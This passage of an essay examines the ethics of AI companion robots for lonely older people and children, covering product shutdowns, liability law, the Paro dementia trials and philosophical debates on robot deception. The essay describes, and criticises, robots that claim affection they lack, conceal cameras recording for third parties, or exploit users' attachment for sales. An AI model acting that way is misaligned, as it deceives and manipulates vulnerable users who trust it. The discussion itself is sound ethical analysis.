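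A trial period at home would reveal things that a workshop cannot. Irfan and colleagues cite a study of 173 people who had used ElliQ for more than 30 days, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. They also report that some users were surprised or annoyed when it started conversations by itself, and that some people in other studies thought it was patronising or talked too much. Someone who feels patronised in the first week can send the robot back. A trial is less useful for detecting slow changes, such as losing the habit of ringing a friend, and by its end a person may be too attached to the robot to judge it objectively.

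The company can monitor what happens after the sale. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want design teams to track whether their intended values are realised in use. The most direct way to do this for a conversational robot is to read its conversations, but that requires collecting the material owners most want to protect. In a poll by Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on technology, 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about AI toys collecting personal information. The National (2025) reports that Miko stated in its own disclaimer that it might share some data with game developers and advertising partners.

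Outside testing intrudes less on privacy. PIRG's researchers talked to the Panda themselves and found that its safeguards faded, so they needed no family's transcripts. A maker could do the same before each update, holding hour-long conversations that continue over several weeks. It could also pay a few volunteers to share their conversations, though people who know that someone is reading may say less than Annie does at night. With either method, the company still would not know how Annie's own conversations are going.

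Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Updates let a maker fix robots already in people's homes, and the improvements in Kumma and Miko 3 show that toy makers can respond to criticism. But updates can also change a companion its owner liked as it was. If Annie has agreed to certain settings, the company should ask her again before an update changes them, but it cannot ask her about every change to a model's choice of words.

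Suppliers and retailers can also intervene. After the 2025 tests, OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). In 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged. But removing a listing does not affect toys that children already have, and withdrawing a model could stop a companion from talking even if its owner had no complaint.

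The National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety* reports that California has enacted a ban on toys with built-in chatbots, and that New York lawmakers have passed a similar moratorium. A ban makes more sense for young children than for Annie, who can understand a robot's limits, try it and send it back. But it also takes the choice away from parents who would have used the better toys carefully.

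These measures can make a harmful reply less likely and easier to notice and correct, but they cannot guarantee that the robot will say the right thing to Annie tonight. A company that finds this risk too high for some users can decide not to sell to them, which is also a decision about the conditions of use.

### When the maker closes

Every measure that relies on updates or monitoring depends on the company staying in business. Embodied's customers learned in December 2024 that the company was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected all Moxie robots to stop functioning, probably within days. Parents had lost several hundred dollars and had to explain the loss of the robot to their children.

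Embodied said in its *Closing FAQs* that a critical funding round had fallen through. It could not offer refunds, though it would try to prioritize purchases from the last 30 days if somebody bought the company or its assets. Its terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice. It promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but if it found a buyer, the data would go to the new owner, who would decide how to use it.

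Embodied also told customers that nobody could replicate its remote services locally. Within weeks, according to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*, there was a plan to do roughly that with OpenMoxie, which runs on the owner's computer. The letter announcing the *OpenMoxie Release* included instructions for owners to install the last official update and follow every step of a setup guide. It referred questions to a Reddit forum because there was no customer support.

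A family with a technically confident parent could keep its robot running. Others presumably could not, and Annie's family would probably have been among them. A design team could have prepared from the start by storing some simple games and stories on the robot, promising notice before any shutdown, and setting aside money to run the servers through the notice period. *What Happens When Robots Die?*, by a robotics newsletter writer, uses Moxie to argue for end-of-life standards across the industry.

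Such plans raise the price of the robot or reduce what it can do. Releasing the software also means giving up control, since the people who rescued Moxie could remove its child-safety filters. But a company can decide all of this before it sells the first robot, without having to predict any conversations.

### Synthetic ethics

Some philosophers think the debate starts in the wrong place. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel propose a "synthetic ethics", in which researchers learn about moral questions by building robots and studying what happens between them and people. The name comes from a scientific method of trying to understand something by building a version of it.

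In outline, researchers would put people and robots together in an experiment, observe the behaviour that emerges and analyse it ethically. They would then use the results to revise the robot and to judge the opportunities and dangers of bringing it into people's lives. Damiano and Dumouchel ask, among other things, how to build robots that strengthen relationships between people instead of offering an escape from them.

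Top-down machine ethics starts with principles to put in the robot, while design ethics starts with values to turn into requirements. Damiano and Dumouchel object to applying a ready-made set of rules to a new technology from outside, and they expect people to learn something new about morality from their encounters with robots. This goes beyond consulting users, because the researchers study what people do with a robot as well as what they say they want.

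They also reject a blanket condemnation of social robots, because they think it leaves ethics unable to guide the people who build them. Such a condemnation cannot, for example, distinguish a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills from a sex robot with a "rape option". *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on how people treat machines as human, accordingly describes synthetic ethics as focused on concrete problems and their solutions.

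Rajaonah and Zio (2022), in *Social Robotics and Synthetic Ethics*, outline how to apply the idea to older people. The researchers would observe older people interacting with a social robot, without taking part themselves, and would also use focus groups and questionnaires. They aim to learn how these interactions could produce ethical expertise "on both sides", in the person and in the robot. This is a research proposal, so it does not yet show that such expertise would develop.

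The approach suits an open-ended exchange well. The Cambridge researchers watched children play and found a problem with turn-taking that a list of forbidden topics would have missed, though they did not present their work as synthetic ethics. A team studying Annie might similarly discover that she talks to the robot mostly after her daughter phones, and ask why.

The team cannot tell from observation alone whether that habit is good for her. Hume's objection to user surveys also applies here, because a norm that emerges between a person and a robot may be bad. Damiano and Dumouchel ask researchers to analyse behaviour ethically, and to do so researchers must bring some standard with them. The two use one themselves in their example of the autistic children, where they approve of the project because it empowers vulnerable people.

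A careful study of older people takes months, and a robot updated every three or four weeks may behave differently before the researchers publish. People also have to live with the robot while the researchers are still learning, so the team needs limits in place from the first day. Synthetic ethics therefore works best for revising a design and cannot replace the initial one.

### Who pays when a robot misbehaves

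The French roboticist Rodolphe Gelin doubts that technology alone can solve the ethical problems of robots that enter people's private lives, and he asks whether the ethics a developer builds into a robot will fit the user's. He calls his own approach pragmatic and concentrates on who is responsible when a robot misbehaves and who will pay for the damage.

This pragmatism differs from van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, which is meant to help a team decide what to build. Gelin's questions matter because a company that expects to pay for harmful conversations has a reason to test long ones, keep its safeguards up to date and avoid situations it cannot handle. The questions do not tell the team what the robot should say to Annie, but the incentive works without anyone having to predict the exact words.

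The incentive to avoid claims can also make a robot worse. A company might have its robot call Annie's daughter whenever Annie mentions feeling sad, or refuse to discuss illness at all. Compensation also comes only after the harm, and it does little to make up for a friendship that Annie let lapse.

It is harder to tell who is responsible when several companies contribute to one robot. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which people at each stage of the AI supply chain called fairness important but treated it as somebody else's problem. In WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys*, Cross says the same happens with toys when the company behind an adult chatbot leaves it to a little-known third party to make the product suitable for children.

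The European Union has now answered part of Gelin's question. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The directive repeals one from 1985, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). According to Inside Privacy, it covers AI and other software, and it allows people to recover money for psychological harm.

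Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text covered products marketed after that date, but a correction changed this to products marketed after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). As of August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the directive fully into national law, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in five countries, including Spain and Greece.

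Suppose Annie lives in the EU and buys a new robot in January 2027. Over several months, its replies deepen her grief, and a doctor diagnoses her with depression. She would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her illness, but not that the company had been careless. Showing this could be very difficult with a language model, so the directive lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and present it in a form people can understand.

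These rules suit an open-ended product quite well, because an injured person can bring a claim even if no one listed the dangerous sentence beforehand. They also apply after the sale. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety-related updates for as long as a product remains within the manufacturer's control. A company that reads such advice would have a financial reason to do the monitoring described above, which reduces privacy.

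The directive leaves much of Gelin's question open, however. Psychological injury has to be medically recognised, so Annie could not claim merely because the robot had embarrassed her or because she now sees fewer people. Countries will continue to differ on compensation for pain and suffering and on one of the main defences, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland excludes that defence, while Germany keeps it. Makers of talking companions will find the defence harder to use now that testers have published how safeguards weaken in long conversations.

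A right to compensation is also of little use against a company like Embodied, which could not refund its customers. The directive extends liability to more of the businesses involved in supplying a product, so an injured owner may be able to claim against another company. Robots marketed before the change remain under the older rules. Irfan and colleagues report that only customers in the United States could buy ElliQ in 2024, so the European directive would not help Anthony Niemiec in Beacon.

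## Whether a robot that seems to care deceives its user

The European liability rules cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. Suppose Annie's robot causes her no such harm. It greets her each morning and tells her it missed her, and she feels better because she believes it. She has nothing to sue over, but some philosophers would say somebody has wronged her.

### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

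The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early and influential case for this view. At the time, the leading robot pet was AIBO, a plastic dog from Sony that could chase a ball and express six "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, suspected that most of its roughly 90,000 buyers wanted a clever gadget. But promotional material called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and researchers were proposing robot pets as company for lonely older people. He objected to that proposal, and his argument has five steps:

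1. A robot pet has no experiences, so it cannot care about its owner.
2. The most important benefits of owning one depend on the owner taking it, consciously or not, for something that does care.
3. People have a duty to themselves to see the world as it is.
4. The owner therefore gets those benefits only by failing in this duty.
5. People who make or supply the robot do wrong if they intend this or can foresee it.

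The second step relies on a comparison with real pets. A dog that greets its owner after work is glad to see her, and it depends on her for food. Sparrow thinks facts like these make her affection for the dog valuable, and that a robot merits only the feelings that suit a car or an antique settee. He imagines connecting our grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing, while they lie in a drab nursing home room. Few people would accept this as a response to the grandparents' loneliness, even if they preferred it.

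He concedes that a robot dog given as entertainment is no worse than a television. In his view, an owner who loves one is foolish rather than unethical, so the moral blame falls on the makers. He also accepts that the argument would no longer apply if engineers ever built a robot with a real personality.

### Owners who know it is a machine

Many owners know that their companion is a robot. Anthony Niemiec felt like a dummy talking to ElliQ, which suggests he didn't take it for a person, and few of the exhibition visitors who had handled robot animals raised deception unprompted. Sparrow expected owners to know this consciously, but he argues that if they really love the robot as they would a pet, they must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief.

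This reply infers the belief from the feeling, so an owner could never refute the reply by sincerely denying the belief. It also ignores how people respond to fiction. Readers cry over characters they know never existed. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) draws on long-standing attempts by philosophers of art to explain this response, and argues that affection for a robot pet need not involve the sentimentality Sparrow condemns.

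The comparison with fiction has limits, since a reader can close the novel, while a robot companion stays in the kitchen and starts conversations. An owner's actions are therefore a better sign than her feelings that she is mistaken about the robot. If Annie cries when her robot breaks down, she may be like a reader who cries over a novel. But if she turns down a weekend at her daughter's because she thinks the robot would be lonely, she is acting on a false belief.

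Some benefits do not depend on a false belief. A reminder works whatever Annie thinks of the machine. Sparrow accepts that stroking a robot with soft fur and a warm body might relax people, and that a robot pet could give people something to talk about with each other. His second premise therefore applies mainly to companionship.

He describes the duty in the third premise as weak and allows that self-deception is sometimes good for people. Breaching the duty becomes a serious failing when someone devotes time and energy to a worthless relationship. But people disagree about whether time with a robot is worthless, and someone who enjoys the pretence on an otherwise empty evening has not obviously wasted it. A woman with advanced dementia who cannot tell a robot from a real seal is not failing in any duty.

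The last step withstands these objections best, although it needs a different basis. Makers can be responsible for a false belief they should have foreseen, even if the person who holds it has done nothing wrong. Sparrow's social objection also holds, because it does not depend on deception. He finds it perverse to invent robot pets for isolated older people when society could give them more human contact.

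### Deception without intent

Makers can answer that they never meant to fool anyone. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who also worked on the ACCOMPANY focus groups, define deception as intentionally creating false beliefs. They argue that Paro involves no deception because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, judge deception by whether someone ends up with a false belief, even if nobody intended it. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible, but the butterfly does not intend to deceive them. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls to bring back memories of parenthood. Many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby and try to feed it, and some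 are willing to give up their own bed for it to sleep in. The manufacturers intended the dolls as toys for children. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives a person if its appearance or behaviour leads them to believe that it understands or loves them.

Deception is common under this definition, so Sharkey and Sharkey do not condemn all of it. They consider it wrong when it harms individuals or society, and they distinguish two sources of harm. One is believing that a robot cares. An older person might neglect her friends for the robot, or tell it secrets without realising who else will receive them, and her relatives might visit less because they think she has company. The other is overestimating what the robot understands. A family might leave it in charge of a child, although it might not be able to tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or poking them into a toaster.

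Sharkey and Sharkey admit that much of this is speculation, because nobody could ethically leave children with only robots for company to see what happens. But their approach is practical for a design team, which can look for false beliefs and their effects without settling what anyone intended. It also makes the EPSRC principle against deceptive design more specific, since that principle does not define deception.

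A test based on harm can still miss a false belief that matters to the user. Annie might be healthy and happy with a robot she believes is fond of her, but mortified if she learned the truth. If she never finds out, the test may detect no harm, even though she could reasonably say that she would have wanted to know.

### Lacking a feeling and hiding a camera

The philosopher John Danaher thinks the debate has run together different kinds of deception. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, separates them by what the robot misrepresents:

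- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell her treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it tells Annie that it missed her.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. In one example, a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

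He would judge a robot's lies about the world by the same rules that apply to people. He argues, however, that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. His partner cannot observe his love for her directly, so she has to judge it by what he does. People are in the same position with a robot, so if its behaviour is consistent and complete enough, they are justified in treating its affection as genuine. He calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. It is a claim about what counts as evidence and leaves open what minds are made of. It also requires more than one signal. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but it would be evidence of sight if the robot's gaze followed people around and it could describe their clothes.

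If Danaher is right, Sparrow cannot simply assume that a robot does not care. But behaviour is weaker evidence when a company has designed it to look like affection. A language model learns from human writing, in which people often say that they missed someone, so it can produce that sentence even if nothing in the robot corresponds to it. A robot that says it missed Annie but behaves as if she had never been away would fail Danaher's demand for consistency. The company could then program it to wait by the door, but this more complete performance would not make the claim any truer.

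Danaher's account of hidden state deception is more convincing. He borrows the idea of *thick relations* from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. These relations, such as those between friends or relatives, carry duties of loyalty that a market exchange does not. Danaher calls it betrayal if a company sells a robot as a friend and the robot secretly records its owner for somebody else. He says the special wrong is hard to explain unless robots really can enter such relations. A simpler explanation is that the company invited the owner's trust and then used it against her. Danaher himself mentions the duties of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, which do not depend on friendship.

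He also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and compares the problem to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a play in which one man writes love letters for another to send. If Annie's robot suggests a check-up, the idea might come from her own goals or from a health plan that wants to cut costs. The owner of a Hyodol doll is deceived about its tracking if she thinks it is only a talking doll, but not if she agreed to the tracking and remembers agreeing. An owner who is deceived may be at more risk from the sensors than from the doll's affectionate voice.

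### The user as a performer

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares robots and other technologies to a magic show, where the audience enjoys being fooled and nobody accuses the magician of wronging them. He builds on the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who observed that a magic trick contains two acts, the one the magician performs and the one the spectators perceive.

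One lesson is that designers should be honest magicians, who create an illusion and also make clear that it is one. Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but thinks it relies too heavily on a strict division between reality and illusion. In his alternative, the user performs too. When Annie wishes her robot good morning, she helps to create the scene, along with the robot, its designers and perhaps a company that wants her data. He would ask what story the robot draws people into and whether that story is good for them, instead of whether the robot's feelings are real. A story of friendship with a robot might suit an adult but not a young child.

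This view suits people who knowingly play along, but it works less well for those who do not know there is a performance. Coeckelbergh asks whether it is good for older people with limited cognitive abilities to take part in a performance of care. Answering that requires finding out what they believe is happening, which brings back the distinction he hoped to do without. Unlike a magic show, a robot companion's performance can also continue for years unless its designers build in interruptions.

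### What the trials of Paro found

Sparrow's second premise is partly a causal claim, which experiments can test. If people benefit from a robot animal because they mistake it for a living creature, a version that shows no signs of life should help them much less.

Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a trial in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned whole homes, so that 138 residents received a working Paro, 140 received a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and 137 received their usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

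In video recordings, residents given a working Paro talked to it and looked at it more than residents given a switched-off one did. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. But scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups. The working robot did better than the switched-off one only at engaging people, which suggests that most of its effect on mood does not depend on simulating life.

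This counts against Sparrow's premise but does not refute it, because some residents may also have taken the motionless seal for a real animal, as others take dolls to be real. It also weakens the case for buying the robot, since a care home that wants calmer residents might do almost as well with a soft toy, which costs far less and raises fewer worries about deception.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study in which 30 residents of a home for older people had sessions with either Paro or a stuffed lion over 18 months. Those with Paro talked more, showed more positive expressions and reported less loneliness, while both groups interacted more with staff. A table in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes a 12-week New Zealand trial that compared 17 people who used Paro with 17 who did activities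 such as crafts or bingo. The table lists slight reductions in depression and loneliness but no main effect on quality of life.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that, over ten weeks with Paro, people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more than the others. If the benefit came from mistaking the robot for an animal, one might expect the opposite, since people with severe dementia are more likely to make that mistake. But severe dementia and agitation can make it harder to engage with anything, so the result is only weak evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on that mistake.

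*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested how often people should use the robot. Researchers assigned six group homes, with 85 residents in all, to one or three sessions a week for a month. In the homes with three sessions, caregiver burden fell by a statistically significant 3.29 points on a questionnaire. The severity of residents' symptoms improved by 1.98 points, which was not significant (p = 0.068). The researchers call this improvement clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample, but a larger trial would have to confirm it. Every home used Paro, so the trial cannot show how the robot compares with a soft toy or a visitor. The clearest benefit was also to the caregivers, and what is convenient for them may not be good for the residents.

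### Attachment and dependence

These trials do not show whether people neglect their friends for a robot, because that could take years and few researchers stay long enough to see it. In her review *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, Deusdad (2024) notes that nobody has followed up the ethical consequences after projects end. She lists increased dependence, disappointment, and difficulty telling reality from imagination among the concerns researchers should address before introducing a robot.

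People do become attached to robots. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre, and others in which adults became attached to robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots. Attachment is not harmful in itself, but it gives a company power over its customers. Matthias Scheutz warns that a company could use their attachment to sell them things. Attachment also makes a shutdown such as Moxie's more painful.

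Lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in machines, so they may become more attached to a robot than other people do. A survey finding that the most attached owners are also the loneliest therefore cannot show whether the robot made them lonely. In the study that Irfan and colleagues cite, most ElliQ users felt less lonely with the robot, but this does not show how they would have felt with more visitors.

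There is more evidence about chatbots, but it concerns different machines and mostly younger people. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. ElliQ also runs on language models, so this is a reason to study its owners over a longer period. The finding is weak evidence about Paro, which cannot hold a conversation.

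### Designing against false impressions

The most obvious precaution is to make a robot look like a machine. This makes it harder to mistake for a living creature, but people may like it less. *Human-robot dynamics*, a review of psychological research by Boch and Thomas, reports that people found animal-like robots more likeable than machine-like ones, with no significant difference between animal-like and human-like robots. An animal form has an advantage over a human one because people don't expect an animal to understand what they confide in it. But it can also make people assume that the robot will go along with their wishes. A machine-like form doesn't prevent attachment either, since some people become attached to their robot vacuum cleaners.

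Designers can also limit what the robot claims about itself. ElliQ could say "good morning" or "you asked me to remind you about your walk" without saying that it had missed Annie. If she asks whether it loves her, it could answer that it is a machine and does not have feelings as she does. The same limits should apply to advertising. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of Cozmo, a small toy robot whose sellers said it had "real emotions". These limits take little away from a conversation about exercise, but they are more of a drawback when Annie talks about her sister and wants some warmth in reply. Even then, ElliQ could say "that sounds very hard", which expresses sympathy without claiming that the robot is sad.

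Scheutz proposed that the law should require robots to keep reminding people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and they think it could spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. Someone reading a novel already knows that the heroine does not exist, and a notice on every page would annoy the reader without changing how she feels. A robot's reminders might fail for the same reason. Disclosure is more useful when it covers something the owner could not guess, such as who receives the sensor data. Annie needs to hear that at the start, whenever it changes, and whenever she asks.

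A robot can address one of the main harms directly by encouraging human contact. It might suggest ringing a friend after a long conversation, or stay quiet while Annie's daughter visits. Such prompts could provide the interruption that the magic show has and the companion lacks. But they can be patronising, and suggesting a call is cruel to somebody who has nobody to ring. A company that earns money from frequent use would also have a reason to make the prompts rare. An outside tester could check how often they appear, and a care service could use them only for people who have someone to call.

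Sharkey and Sharkey go further and suggest a default ban on robots for sensitive uses, such as those for young children or vulnerable older people, until the maker provides convincing evidence of benefit, much as drug companies must. This would stop companies from relying on good intentions, but it would also delay robots that help, and small companies might not be able to afford the trials. The evidence would have to include more than a comparison with usual care, which in the Paro research would have made the robot's electronics look more useful than they are.

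### When disclosure does not work

All of these measures depend on the owner being able to understand and remember what the robot is. Suppose that years later Annie has dementia, and a nurse gives her a robot seal and explains that it is a machine. Annie nods, but ten minutes later asks whether anyone has fed it. The nurse could explain again, but Annie may forget again, or remember just long enough to feel foolish. If she grieves each time she learns that the seal is not alive, repeated disclosure makes her unhappy without making her better informed.

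Staff can still avoid making the deception worse. A nurse can put the seal on Annie's lap and ask "would you like to hold this?" without telling her that it is alive. But if the nurse says the seal will be sad unless Annie finishes her lunch, she is using a false belief to control her. When Annie asks about food, the nurse could say that the seal does not need any, which is true and will probably calm her.

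The full explanation then has to go to somebody who can use it, such as the relative who makes decisions for Annie. That person should know what the robot records, what evidence there is that it helps, and when staff will take it away. Deusdad lists advance directives among the things to consider, and one from Annie could guide the relative, though it might not match what Annie enjoys now. Annie may still be deceived if the relative consents, because consent only makes the relative responsible for judging whether the comfort is worth the deception.

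Staff should also watch for harm. If Annie cannot sleep because she is worried about the seal, the false belief is hurting her, and a soft toy that doesn't seem to need looking after might be better. If she is calm with it, and nurses and family still visit as often as before, the case for letting her keep it is strong, since it can comfort her without anyone lying to her.

### What the law requires

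China has gone furthest in regulating machines that simulate human relationships. Its rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 shows the regulators' aims, though not every duty in the final text. It covered products and services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public through text, images, sound or video. It would have required providers to make clear to people that they were dealing with AI, and to prompt a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact and from simulating an older user's relatives.

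That definition depends on the kind of interaction, not on whether the machine has a body. A talking robot sold as a companion in China would therefore seem to qualify, while Paro, which makes seal noises, probably would not. A doll like Hyodol would be hard to classify, because it talks like a grandchild without imitating any particular one.

The European Union's AI Act has no special category for companions, but three of its provisions bear on them:

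| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (Article 5) | Bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Vulnerable people (Article 5) | Bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
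| Disclosure (Article 50) | Requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and includes systems that influence physical environments, so a robot that runs on a language model is covered if a company sells it in the EU. It is less certain whether simple robot pets are covered, because the definition requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Paro adapts to the way people stroke it, so a regulator would have to look at how it adapts to decide whether it is covered.

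The two bans apply to practices whose objective *or effect* is to distort behaviour. A company therefore cannot escape the ban on exploiting vulnerable people by saying that it meant no harm, which is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's view. But the threshold of significant harm is high. A robot that persuades a man with dementia to spend his savings on upgrades could well cross it, but one that tells Annie it missed her would not, unless this were part of a more harmful practice.

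The disclosure duty covers only whether people know they are dealing with AI, which is usually obvious with a talking lamp. It does not require the robot to explain that it has no feelings, and other laws, chiefly on data protection, govern what its maker must tell people about recordings. The Act's test is whether the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, though its introductory text says providers should take account of age and disability when a system is meant for vulnerable groups. For a robot made for people with dementia, a notice on the box or a sentence at first use would be a poor way to do that.
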